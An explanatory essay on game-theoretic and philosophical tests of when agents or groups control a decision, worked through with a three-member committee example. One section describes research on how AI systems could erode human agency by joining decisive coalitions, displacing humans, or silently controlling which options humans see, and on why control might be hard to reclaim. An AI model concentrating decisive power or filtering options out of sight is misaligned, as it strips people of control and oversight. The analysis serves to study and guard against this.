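# When a Group of Agents Controls a Decision: Criteria and Counterfactual Tests

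## What it means to say that a group controls a decision

A person or group controls a decision when their preferences determine the outcome and the outcome matches those preferences. People say that electorates, juries, boards and trade unions control decisions, but such claims are often hard to check. A voter can be on the winning side of every election in her life without having changed the result of any of them. A majority can go decades without using the votes it has to change a law. Game theorists, political philosophers and social choice theorists (who study how individual preferences combine into collective decisions) have developed several accounts of what control requires, which conflict partly because words like "power" and "influence" refer to more than one relation.

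### A committee of three

Ann, Ben and Cleo are the three members of a town committee that must vote yes or no on a new library. The proposal passes if at least two of them vote yes. In game theory, the three members are the *players*, a yes or no vote is an *action*, and the possible *outcomes* are that the proposal passes or fails. There are eight possible combinations of votes, and the proposal passes in four of them.

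The *game form* is the set of rules that fix what each player can do and which outcome follows. These rules don't depend on who wants the library. A game consists of a game form and the players' *preferences*, meaning each player's ranking of the outcomes. Preferences also vary in strength. A *type* is one possible set of preferences a player might have, including their strength. For example, Ann has one type if she is desperate for the library, another if she is mildly in favour, and a third if she is against it.

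The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) points out that we can choose how finely to describe the outcomes. This choice affects who controls what. If the only outcomes are "passes" and "fails", Ann alone can guarantee neither, but if the outcomes also include whether the minutes show her voting against, she has complete control of that part.

A game form can also obscure whether a participant is able to affect the decision. The encyclopedia's example is the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome, from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes for the proposal, which was impossible because each of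 them had an even number of votes. On proposals from elsewhere, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could matter as the fourth country alongside France, Germany and Italy.

Game theorists use *solution concepts* to predict the likely outcomes of a game from its rules and the players' preferences. The most relevant one here is *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which no player gains by changing her own action while the others keep to theirs. Suppose all three members want the library. All voting yes is an equilibrium, but so is all voting no, because any one member who switched to yes would still lose by two votes to one.

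### What would have happened otherwise

The claim that Ann's vote made the difference is *counterfactual*, meaning that it is about what would have happened if something had been different. Counterfactual claims are easy to confuse with claims about what usually happens together. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny 2023) gives the example of two newspapers that always report the same events. Each is certain to cover a scandal when it breaks, but it does not follow that if one had not covered it, the other would not have either.

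Their other example is a man called Jones, who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain is likely on the days he prays and unlikely on other days, but his prayers don't affect the weather. We would wrongly conclude that he can make it rain if we reasoned that, had he not prayed today, the forecast would have been for dry weather, and so it probably would not have rained. This reasoning changes the past to explain the change in his behaviour, which philosophers call *backtracking*. Ingham and Kolodny avoid it by holding history fixed up to the moment of action and changing only the action.

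The same mistake is much less obvious in politics. A boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so a worker who votes yes will lose her job if the proposal fails. Everyone votes no. Backtracking would let someone argue that if any one worker had voted yes, it would have been because the boss had never made the threat, so all the others would have voted yes too. Each worker then seems able to bring in the union together with the rest. Ingham and Kolodny plausibly say that it would be a cruel joke for the boss to tell the workers this.

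The rule must also apply to preferences, since they have causes too. If Ann and Ben take their opinions from the same newspaper, asking what would happen if Ann wanted something else means changing her preference while leaving the newspaper and Ben's preference as they are. Asking about Ann and Ben as a pair means changing both preferences at once, which is a different but also valid supposition.

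### Influence without direction

Influence is any effect an agent has on a decision, whether or not it moves the decision in the direction the agent wants. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes influence from control with an example that Ingham (2015) retells in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*. Somebody who stands in the middle of a junction waving his hands influences the traffic, since he causes chaos. A police officer who does the same also controls the traffic, because the officer's signals direct it into a pattern.

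Moving a decision in some direction isn't quite enough to control it, because the direction may be the wrong one. Ingham describes a case in which a government responds to a citizen by moving away from what she wants. The government can choose policy x, y or z. It prefers z to x and x to y, but it has to respect any principle that both of its citizens accept. At first both accept a principle that rules out z, so the government picks x. The second citizen objects to x because she also holds a stricter principle that permits only y. She then replaces both principles with one that permits only x, the policy the government has already chosen. But now the citizens share no principle that rules out z, so the government switches to z, which she rejected before and still rejects.

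The citizen's change of mind moved the policy, so she had influence, but she would have been better off if nobody had noticed it. Ingham criticizes Pettit's own model of popular control, in which government must comply with the norms that all citizens accept. He proves that such a system can avoid perverse responses of this kind only if one citizen's attitudes alone determine policy.

Similarly, suppose Ann and Ben on the committee dislike Cleo so much that they vote against whatever she says she favours. As long as she speaks honestly, she has plenty of influence, but the vote always goes against her. If she realises this and announces the opposite of what she wants, she always gets her way. So whether an influence amounts to control can depend on how well the agent understands it.

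### Success without control

*Success* is getting the outcome one prefers, whether or not one had anything to do with it. Dora lives in the town and has no vote on any proposal, but her tastes happen to match those of the committee's majority, so she always gets what she wants. She controls none of the decisions, because they would stay the same if her tastes changed. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, gives the harsher example of a slave whose preferences always match his master's. The slave is always successful but may have no power at all.

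The political theorist Brian Barry divided success into luck and decisiveness. In the passage that *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes, a person's luck is how likely she is to get her way if she makes no effort, and her decisiveness is how much an effort would add to that likelihood. Suppose that Ben and Cleo, on the committee, vote by tossing coins, and that a coin also decides Ann's vote whenever she makes no effort. Ann then gets her way half the time without trying, so her luck is 1/2. If she votes as she wishes, she loses only when both the others vote against her, so she gets her way three times in four and her decisiveness is 1/4. Dora's luck is 1 and her decisiveness is 0. She succeeds more often than any member of the committee, but that is no reason to think she runs the town.

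Whether somebody counts as successful also depends on where his preferences come from. A robber says "your money or your life", and the victim hands over his wallet and lives. Given the choice in front of him, he got what he preferred. Braham concludes that one cannot credit somebody with success without looking at the source of the preference and the circumstances. The slave's case suggests the same, because if the master has shaped the slave's wishes, the match between them is not even a matter of luck.

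### Collections and group agents

Groups add a difficulty because the word "group" covers two kinds of thing. A *collection* is just some people, such as everyone in the town who wants a library. A *group agent* has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them as one body, as the committee does when it votes and records a decision. According to *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013), Thomas Hobbes already drew this distinction. He thought that a popular assembly has a will, which is whatever its majority enacts, but that outside the assembly the same citizens are a crowd with neither actions nor a will.

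Voting is not enough to make a group an agent. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, describes a pattern of votes that he calls the discursive dilemma, which can arise in the committee. Suppose the committee's members vote on whether the town can afford a library, whether it needs one, and whether both are true. Ann thinks both are true. Ben thinks the town can afford a library but doesn't need it. Cleo thinks the town needs one but can't afford it. A majority votes that the town can afford a library and a majority votes that it needs one, but a majority also votes that the two are not both true, so the committee's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Christian List and Pettit generalised this in 2002 into an impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee consistent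 judgements.

A group agent therefore needs some further procedure. It might vote separately on whether the library is affordable and whether it is needed, and let the conclusion follow from those votes. This committee would then build a library that two of its three members would have rejected. So a group agent can control a decision that most of its members, taken as a collection, do not control, and control has to be assessed separately for the group agent and for that collection.

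Pettit thinks the difference matters a great deal for democracy. On what he calls the command theory, a state is legitimate if the people, as one group agent, have command over it. He objects that some individuals will not share in the collective will, and that a state that obeys it may still dominate them. He would rather have individuals share equally in controlling the state. Cleo would be in a similar position to those individuals if Ann and Ben always outvoted her, because she would have very little control over the library even though her committee controls it.

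Collections can control things too, even when none of their members does. Ingham and Kolodny imagine a country of 2,000,001 white and 1,000,000 black voters that regularly votes on white supremacy, with every white voter in favour and every black voter against. No single ballot ever changes the result. Yet if all the white voters had voted the other way, the measure would have failed, whereas the black voters could not have defeated it by any combination of votes. The white majority is decisive as a group and its members are not decisive as individuals. (The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that each member of such a majority does have more power, because others are disposed to act in concert with him. Ingham and Kolodny reply that the argument needs backtracking.)

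It may be unclear what a collection of agents wants. Ingham gives the example of a government that can escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. One group of citizens prefers escalating to ending and ending to carrying on. A second prefers ending to carrying on and carrying on to escalating. A third prefers carrying on to escalating and escalating to ending. If any two of the groups make up a majority, then whatever the government does, a majority would have preferred something else. The political scientist William Riker took such cycles to show that "the will of the people" is an empty phrase. Ingham answers that citizens in an assembly can control policy without having a collective will, since any majority of them can vote down any proposal. The cycle can't arise for Ann, Ben and Cleo because they have only two options, yes and no.

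### Three tests

Ingham's answer relies on one of three tests for control. Under the *forcing test*, a group controls an outcome if it has a joint action that secures the outcome whatever everyone else does. Game theorists list what each group can secure in an *effectivity function*. Under the *preference test*, an agent or group controls a decision when the outcome would follow its preferences if they were different. A single agent's *menu* is the set of outcomes it can reach in this way while everyone else's preferences stay fixed. Under the *equilibrium test*, a group controls a decision when its members, if they all cared enough, would take the needed actions given what each expects of the others.

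To secure an outcome, a group must be able to force it, not just make it possible. In one of Ingham's examples, an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority of the ballots and a hundred dice then all come up six. The voters can make his removal possible, but they cannot secure it because they do not control the dice.

The forcing test requires only the game form, not the agents' preferences. Braham sees this as a merit because, he argues, power is an ability, and abilities do not change with people's preferences. His opponents in the study of voting power reply that a measure ignoring preferences misses the strategic side of power.

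The three tests can give different results for the committee. Suppose Ann is certain to vote yes and Ben is certain to vote no. The result is then whatever Cleo wants, so she passes the preference test. But she fails the forcing test, because if Ann and Ben had voted the same way, she could not have changed the result.

Suppose Ann and Ben face the same threat as the workers, so that anyone who votes for the library loses their job if the proposal fails. Cleo opposes the library. Ann and Ben can still force the proposal through, since two votes are enough. But if each expects the other to vote no, both will vote no, however much they want the library, because anyone who votes yes alone will be fired and the proposal will still fail. They pass the forcing test but fail the equilibrium test. Game theorists call this coordination failure. As long as Ann and Ben have those expectations, they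 also fail the preference test, because the proposal fails whether or not they want it.

The preference test and the equilibrium test can give different results when acting is slightly inconvenient. In a variant of the earlier example, Cleo still has the casting vote but is abroad and must cut short a holiday to use it. Without her vote, there is a tie and the proposal fails. If she only mildly favours the library, she stays away and the outcome goes against her preference, but if she cares a lot, she flies home and gets it built. She passes the equilibrium test, which supposes that she cares enough, but whether she passes the preference test depends on which strengths of preference one tries.

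The tests can also give different results for a whole country. Ingham describes a regime he calls class rule, in which anyone may stand for office but only members of a privileged class do. They all share a view of good policy that most other people reject, and none of the candidates cares about office for its own sake. Any majority of voters can remove any incumbent, but the replacement will hold the same view. The majority therefore passes the forcing test on who holds office but completely fails the preference test on what the laws are, because policy would stay the same whatever the voters came to want. Riker's theory of democracy requires only that voters be able to remove officials, and by that standard there is nothing wrong with the regime.

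## Control as the ability to force an outcome

To apply the forcing test to a whole set of rules, we work out what every group, from a single player to all the players together, could secure whatever everyone else does. The game theorists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg used the effectivity function for this in 1982, in their work on voting in committees.

### What each group can secure

A group is *effective* for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result is in that set. An *effectivity function* E lists, for each group C, all the sets for which C is effective. Ann alone can guarantee only that the library proposal either passes or fails, which would be true without her, so E(Ann) contains only {passes, fails}. Ann and Ben together are effective for {passes} and for {fails}. They are also effective for {passes, fails}, because a group that can keep the result inside a set can keep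 it inside any set that contains it.

The function lists sets because a group may be able to rule out some options without being able to pick one. It also shows how much a group's power depends on the rules rather than on its number of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the six countries of the Treaty of Rome deciding how many millions to spend on protecting their borders. France, Germany and Italy have enough votes, 12 in total, to set any sum if the proposal comes from the Commission, but otherwise they need a fourth country.

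Some distributions of power are impossible under any rules. If Ann and Ben can make the proposal pass, Cleo cannot have the power to make it fail. And if two groups have no members in common, and one can keep the result inside X while the other can keep it inside Y, together they can keep it inside both X and Y. Valentin Goranko, Wojciech Jamroga and Paolo Turrini proved in 2013 that the powers in every game meet these conditions and some more technical ones, and that any list of powers that meets them all belongs to some game. Someone designing a constitution could therefore check whether a distribution of power is possible before looking for rules that produce it.

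*Coalition logic*, which Marc Pauly developed in 2001, is a formal language for reasoning about what groups can force. The formula [C]p means that group C can bring it about that p is true. If Ann and Ben can get the library approved and Cleo can have her objection recorded in the minutes, one of the logic's axioms implies that the three together can bring about both. Pauly proved that his axioms are enough to derive every statement of the language that holds under all possible rules.

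### Acting first and acting last

There are two ways to understand what a group can secure against everyone else, and they differ over who has to commit first. A group is *alpha-effective* for X if it has one joint action that keeps the result in X against every action of the others. It is *beta-effective* for X if it has some answer to every action of the others that keeps the result in X. If a is the group's joint action, b is what the others do, and o(a, b) is the outcome, the definitions are:

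- Alpha: there is an a such that, for every b, o(a, b) is in X.
- Beta: for every b, there is an a such that o(a, b) is in X.

The forcing test uses the alpha version. A group that is alpha-effective for an outcome is also beta-effective for it, because the same action works whatever the others do, but a beta-effective group may not be alpha-effective. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails at the same time, and the only outcomes are a match or a difference. Neither player is alpha-effective for a match, since whichever side she picks, the other can pick the opposite. But each is beta-effective for a match, because for either side the other might pick, she has a choice that matches it. Each is likewise beta-effective for a difference. If one player wants a match and the other wants a difference, both are beta-effective for what they want, even though only one of them can get it.

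Now suppose that the second player sees the first player's coin before she chooses. She can plan to copy it, which secures a match whatever he chooses. Moving last with this information has turned her beta-effectiveness into alpha-effectiveness. The first player still cannot force anything, and he has also lost his beta-effectiveness, because none of his choices prevents a match if she copies him.

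Moving last helps less on the committee. If Cleo votes after the others, she decides the result when they split, but she can't stop the proposal if both have voted yes, so she isn't even beta-effective for making it fail. In general, a group is beta-effective for X exactly when the others can't force a result outside X. The order of moves therefore matters most where neither side can force anything when they choose at the same time.

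Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control*, build both definitions out of simpler parts. One of their operators means that a group can make something true if everyone else keeps their present choices. Another means that something stays true however the others change theirs. Applying the two operators in one order gives alpha-effectiveness, and applying them in the other order gives beta-effectiveness. The first operator alone describes a weaker ability than either. If the coins show heads and tails, for example, either player could have produced a match by choosing differently. Likewise, Cleo could have changed the result of a vote on which Ann and Ben split.

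Troquard and colleagues also point out that coalition logic describes who has which powers but not where those powers come from. In their own system, each player controls a separate set of switches, and the positions of all the switches determine the outcome. In the coin game, each player has complete control of one of the two switches, but neither can force a match.

### Blocking, choosing and dictating

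A game with more outcomes shows that a player can have some power to force outcomes without being able to choose the result. In an example from Troquard and colleagues, each of two players has two switches, and so four possible actions. One player picks a row of the grid below, the other picks a column, and the outcome is x, y or z.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
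| Row 1 | x | x | z | z |
| Row 2 | z | x | z | y |
| Row 3 | z | z | y | y |
| Row 4 | z | z | x | z |

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, calls an action *potent* if it rules out at least one outcome. In the grid, rows 1 and 4 rule out y, row 3 rules out x, and row 2 rules out nothing. The column player can also rule out either x or y, so both players have what Miller calls *preclusive power*. Neither has *affirmative power*, which requires an action that rules out every outcome but one. Since z appears in every row and every column, neither player can prevent it. Neither can force it when they move simultaneously, but a player who moved last, after seeing the other's choice, could always get it.

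A group has a *veto* if it can force one particular outcome, usually the status quo. If the committee had to be unanimous to approve a library, each member would have a veto, since any one of them could make the proposal fail. Several people can have vetoes at once only because they can all force the same outcome. Miller shows that whenever two groups with no common members both have affirmative power, they have it over the same single outcome.

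A group is *all-powerful* if it can force any outcome, and the rules are *dictatorial* if a single player is all-powerful. A member with a veto can make the library proposal fail, but she can't make it pass. To control the decision in both directions, a group has to be all-powerful over the options.

Miller also classifies whole sets of rules. In the coin game, neither player alone has a potent action, and he calls such rules *maximally weak*. Majority voting on the committee is *maximally strong*, because whenever we divide the members into two groups, one of them is all-powerful. Rules are *determinate* if a group can force any outcome that the others cannot block. The coin game is not determinate, because neither player can block a match but neither can force one. Making rules more determinate, for example by letting the second player see the first coin, gives some groups more power to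 force outcomes without taking any from the rest.

### Power through other people

Members of large organisations usually give orders instead of voting on everything, and those who receive them may give orders to others. Hu and Shapley (2003), in *On authority distributions in organizations*, model this with a *command game* for each member, which lists the groups whose orders that member must obey. The list depends on the issue, since an employer can tell an employee what to do at work but not how to vote in a presidential election.

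We determine how far a group's orders reach by first finding everyone it can command directly. We then add those people to the group and repeat the step with the enlarged group until it stops growing. The result is the original group's *command scope*. The procedure must end because each step before the last adds at least one person, and the number of people is finite.

One example has ten members, numbered 0 to 9. Member 3 can command 7 and 8, and 7 can command 9, so 3 reaches 9 in two steps. Member 3 needs the agreement of both 7 and 8 to act, unless member 0 and one of them together order him to. But since he commands them both, he can order them to agree, so he commands himself at the second step. The group of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 needs three steps to command everyone. It commands members 0 to 6 at the first step, adds 7 and 8 at the second with the help of member 3, and reaches 9 through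 7 at the third.

Someone can have the authority to command a person without the power to force what that person does. A private may have to obey his sergeant, his captain and his colonel. If the captain could force him to stay and the colonel could force him to leave, he would have to do both when their orders conflict, which is impossible. So at least one of them can't force him. For this reason, Hu and Shapley define a stricter relation, *complete power*. A group has complete power over a member if everyone whose orders or agreement could count for that member is either in the group or already under its complete power.

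Suppose that member 1 can command member 2, and that either of them can command member 3. Only member 1 has complete power over member 3, because member 1 can also dictate the orders member 2 gives. The difference between command and complete power can be large. The group of six that can command the whole organisation of ten has complete power over only five members (1, 2, 4, 5 and 6). Hu and Shapley also compare a library's public computer, which any user can command, with a password-protected computer, which only the owner and those the owner lets in can command.

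Under this definition, an organisation is democratic if no group can command any member without that member's agreement, so only the entire membership can command everybody. An organisation in which a majority can outvote a minority and enforce the result on everyone doesn't meet this demanding standard.

### Groups of humans and AI systems

The forcing test does not depend on what kind of agent the players are. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use this to describe how people might lose control of collective decisions to AI systems. They work with *decisive coalitions*, which are sets of agents that can settle a choice between options by agreeing on it. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed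 among the agents, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human or AI.

The committee is an example of why it helps to have more than one metric. Suppose the town adds two AI systems as voting members and keeps majority rule, so a proposal now needs three of five votes. Later, the town replaces Cleo with a third AI system.

| Members | Size of minimal coalitions | Only humans | Mixed | Only AI systems |
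|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI systems | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AI systems | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The last three columns count the minimal coalitions of each kind. When the AI systems arrive, the humans can still settle any question by themselves, but only if all three agree. After Cleo leaves, the humans need an AI system's vote to settle anything, while the AI systems can settle any question by themselves. The size and total number of the minimal coalitions have not changed, and only the composition metric shows that the power to decide has passed from the humans to the AI systems.

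These changes illustrate two of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux say AI could erode human agency. *Disenfranchisement* removes humans from decisions, and *AI enfranchisement* makes AI systems members of the groups that decide. In the third, *agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the humans. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes agenda control as the subtlest, because people would not know about the options an AI system had left out.

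Agenda control is also the hardest to find by counting coalitions. If an AI system draws up a shortlist of building projects and leaves out the library, any two of the three human members can still force through any project on the list. Somebody who looked only at the final vote would conclude that nothing had changed. The loss appears only if we include the drawing up of the list in the game form, and then no group of humans can secure a library. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes agenda control in a similar way, as a reduction in what a human can guarantee before anyone contests a particular choice. (Whoever sets the agenda can have great power even over people who vote freely on every proposal.)

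In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it affects what it can decide. Power is then concentrated, but not necessarily in AI systems. If the town let Ann decide everything alone, the committee would already be in the end state. Boudreaux has in mind the case where AI systems are in control, and he gives reasons why people might not be able to reverse it. The AI systems would have to agree to give the power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and AI systems would be hard to remove from all the institutions that had come to depend on them.

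Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government and military operations. They also want organisations to track the composition of these coalitions over time and test whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. People also influence institutions in ways that an analysis of coalitions doesn't capture. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may weaken both explicit controls such as voting and the implicit influence people have because institutions need their participation. For example, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has some reason to keep them content even if they have no vote.

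One warning sign Boudreaux would look for is how often humans override an AI system's recommendations. That frequency describes how people behave. A board that could overrule its AI adviser every week but never does has the same decisive coalitions as one that overrules it constantly.

### Powers that nobody uses

The main objection to the forcing test is that it counts joint actions that are available to a group even if the group will never take them. An effectivity function leaves out what the members want, what they would lose by acting and what they expect of each other. Almost any dictator would fall if enough of his subjects refused to obey him on the same day. Under the forcing test, those subjects control whether he stays in office, though most of them would not say they do.

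A group can leave its power unused even without conflicting interests or threats. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example about border protection, a budget needs 12 votes to pass, and every country would rather agree on any sum than on none. France and the Netherlands want to spend exactly 5 million, Belgium wants between 4 and 5 million, and Italy wants between 5 and 10 million. Together these four have 12 votes, so they can force a budget of 5 million, which is acceptable to all of them. But suppose that Italy and the Netherlands vote for 10 million, Germany votes for 1 million, and the other three vote for 5 million. The 5 million budget gets 7 votes, and no country has more than 4 votes to add to it. No country can produce an agreement by changing only its own vote, so the deadlock is an equilibrium.

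Coalition logic can express that the four countries are able to secure 5 million, but it is too weak to express this problem because it can't define an equilibrium. A 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard suggests that expectations matter under almost all rules. Gibbard showed that rules with at least three possible outcomes must be dictatorial if they always give every player, whatever she wants, an action that is at least as good for her as any other no matter what the rest do. Under non-dictatorial rules with three or more outcomes, some players will therefore sometimes need to guess what the others will do before they can tell how best to act. This means that knowing what a group could force, and exactly what its members want, isn't enough to determine what they would do.

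Defenders of the test can reply that it is meant for judging rules. Miller holds that game forms, not games, are the right way to represent constitutions and voting procedures. This is reasonable because a constitution may last for centuries, and nobody can predict what its citizens will want. If a constitution gives a majority the power to remove a government, and the majority never does so because it is content or badly organised, we would not usually call that a defect in the constitution. The dispute over whether to measure voting power with or without preferences is partly about the same point. The reply supports using the test to compare constitutions, but it does not support the claim that a particular majority controls its government now.

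Even when comparing rules, a list of forceable outcomes can miss important differences. In the earlier example, anyone who votes for a failed proposal loses their job, so Ann and Ben may both vote against a library they want. Now suppose the members vote aloud one at a time, with Ann first, Ben second and Cleo, who opposes the library, last. If Ann votes yes, Ben can see that his own yes will get the library approved and protect both their jobs, so he votes yes too. Ann can foresee this, so she has good reason to vote yes. Under both procedures, any two members can force either result and no single member can force anything, so the effectivity functions for passing and failing are identical. But only open, successive voting gives Ann and Ben a way to overcome their fear of being the only one to vote yes.

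## Testing one agent's control by changing its preferences

We apply the preference test to a single agent by changing what that agent wants, keeping the rules and everyone else's preferences fixed, and seeing which outcomes result. We can't learn this from an effectivity function, because it doesn't include preferences.

### Getting what one would want

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed an early version of this test in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), where he wanted a framework for questions such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. Roughly, he held that a person has power over an issue if she would get one outcome if she wanted it and the opposite outcome if she wanted that instead. Both conditions are necessary. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get her wish, but she has no power over the sunrise, because the sun would rise even if she wanted it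 to stay down.

The result depends on when we change the preference. In *Power, time, and cost*, Goldman discusses an objection to his analysis from the philosopher David Braybrooke. The analysis implies that in 1940 Richard Nixon, then a young lawyer in California, already had the power to nominate Warren Burger for Chief Justice in 1970, since the right actions over thirty years could get him there. It also implies that a twelve-year-old boy in the 1970s might have had the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 baseball season. Braybrooke objects that these people may be able to acquire such powers but do not have them yet. He seems right, at least if the question is who controls a particular decision. To answer that question, we should change the preference shortly before the decision and leave people in the positions they hold at the time.

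Goldman also thought that power works through a person's actions. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, disagrees, and describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he says anything. Brian Barry would have called someone who gets what he wants without intervening a passive beneficiary of other people's activities. But the godfather is not just lucky, as Dora is when her tastes happen to match the committee's, because his henchmen would act differently if his wishes changed.

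Abizadeh's own criterion for power over a possible outcome, which he calls the *welcome test*, is whether the outcome would come about if the person favoured it. John Stuart Mill passed this test with regard to his wife, because Victorian law would have let him get his way, although he deplored having this power and may have refused to use it. However, the welcome test is only the first half of Goldman's definition, so by itself it doesn't distinguish the godfather's power from everyone's "power" over the sunrise.

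### Actual and shadow outcomes

Goldman's definition gives a yes-or-no answer. The economists Napel and Widgrén proposed a graded measure in *Strategic Power Revisited* (2002) and developed it further in a 2004 article. They compare the actual outcome with a *shadow outcome*, what would have happened if the player had acted differently or wanted something else.

Suppose that the committee has approved the library and is deciding how much to spend on books, from 0 to 1 million. Each member has an ideal amount and prefers sums closer to it. Under majority rule the result is the middle one of the three ideals. If Ben's ideal is 0.3 and Cleo's is 0.7, the result depends on Ann's ideal as follows:

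- If Ann's ideal is below 0.3, the committee spends 0.3.
- If it is between 0.3 and 0.7, the committee spends exactly what she wants.
- If it is above 0.7, the committee spends 0.7.

Napel and Widgrén measure Ann's power by how much the outcome would move if her ideal moved slightly, that is, by the derivative of the outcome with respect to her ideal. Her power is 1 when her ideal is in the middle and 0 when it is on either side.

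In another of their examples, an agenda setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters. If fewer than four accept, the status quo of 0 remains. Suppose the agenda setter's ideal is 1 and the voters' ideals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The voter at 0.1 would reject anything above 0.2, so the agenda setter needs the voter at 0.4, who will accept up to 0.8. The offer is therefore 0.8. If this voter's ideal fell by 0.1, to 0.3, the offer would fall twice as far, to 0.6, so the voter's power on this measure is 2.

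That is twice the power Ann has in the middle of the committee, but it does the voter little good. An outcome of 0.8 is as far from her ideal as the status quo is, so she would be just as happy with no offer. Napel and Widgrén recognise that sensitivity is not all that matters, since one of their criteria for power is whether the change in the outcome would match the change in preference. Here the outcome moves in the right direction but too far.

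The example also shows why it matters whether we vary actions or preferences. If the voter at 0.4 voted no, the offer would fail and the outcome would drop to 0. If her preferences changed instead, the agenda setter would make a different offer, so the others' actions can change even when we hold their preferences fixed.

Napel and Widgrén compare the players before anyone knows their ideals by averaging each player's power over the possible ideals. If every ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agenda setter's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15.

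They designed this measure partly to correct an index that Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed in 1999, which used the average distance between the outcome and a player's ideal. Napel and Widgrén object that this measures success rather than power. In their example, four boys are deciding what to do in the afternoon. The oldest makes a proposal and the other three vote on it. The oldest boy's little brother comes along but has no vote, and he tends to like what his brother likes. On average, the group's activities will be closer to the little brother's wishes than to those of the boys who vote, so the index would rank him as more powerful than them.

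### Menus

Sensitivity depends on what an agent currently wants. If Ann's ideal is 0.1, changing it slightly doesn't affect the book budget, but a larger change would. Her *menu*, the set of outcomes she can reach by varying her preferences, includes every sum from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever she wants now.

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) build a general theory of power from menus. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. If one agent reports r and the others report s, the mechanism f produces the outcome f(r, s). The agent's menu given s is the set of outcomes f(r, s) as r ranges over all her possible preferences.

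For the original vote on the library, we can write out Ann's menus in full. The table compares majority rule with two dictatorships.

| What the others want | Majority rule | Ann as dictator | Ben as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben yes, Cleo yes | passes | passes, fails | passes |
| Ben yes, Cleo no | passes, fails | passes, fails | passes |
| Ben no, Cleo yes | passes, fails | passes, fails | fails |
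| Ben no, Cleo no | fails | passes, fails | fails |

A dictator's menu always contains every outcome, and everyone else's contains only one. Under majority rule, Ann has a choice exactly when the others disagree.

An agent can have two outcomes in her menu and still lack control. When Ann and Ben vote against whatever Cleo says she favours, her menu contains both outcomes, but if she reports her true preference she always gets the one she doesn't want. Basteck and Lojkine therefore consider only mechanisms that are *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report.

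Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives every agent an outcome that is at least as good for her as anything else in her menu. An agent's menu depends only on what the others report, so she can't enlarge it by lying. If she already gets the best outcome in it, she has no reason to lie. Otherwise, some other report would get her a better outcome, so the mechanism isn't strategy-proof. In the agenda-setting example, the voter at 0.4 doesn't get the best outcome in her menu. If the agenda setter had to rely on her word, the voter could claim that her ideal was 0.2 and receive an offer of 0.4, her true ideal.

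Under a strategy-proof mechanism, if Ann's menu contains both results, she gets whichever one she prefers. We can therefore use her menu to determine both whether she influences the result and in which direction.

### Freedom and power over others

People often care about only part of an outcome. If three colleagues are dividing three offices, each may care only about which office she gets. Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same for an agent if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. They call an agent's menu of outcomes that matter to her own interests her *freedom*, and her menu of outcomes that matter to other people her *power over others*.

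Suppose the colleagues choose offices in a fixed order, a rule known as *serial dictatorship*. The second and third both like office A best, then B, then C. The first colleague's freedom is the full set of three offices. If she takes A, the second gets B and the third gets C. If she takes B, they get A and C, and if she takes C, they get A and B. She can therefore produce three different results for the pair, but she can only move the second colleague between A and B, and the third between B and C. She has this power even if she doesn't care which offices they get.

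Among strategy-proof mechanisms, more freedom also makes people better off. An agent has at least as much freedom under one mechanism as under another if, whatever the others want, her menu under the first contains everything in her menu under the second. One mechanism *Pareto-dominates* another if it is never worse for anyone, whatever people's preferences are, and is sometimes better for someone. Basteck and Lojkine prove that one strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates another exactly when it gives every agent at least as much freedom and at least one agent more.

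One direction follows from Hammond's theorem, because adding outcomes to a menu never makes its best outcome worse. For the other direction, suppose that the first mechanism is never worse for Ann, but that her menu under the second contains an outcome z that is not in her menu under the first. If Ann liked z best, she would get it under the second mechanism but not under the first, so the first would be worse for her, which contradicts the assumption.

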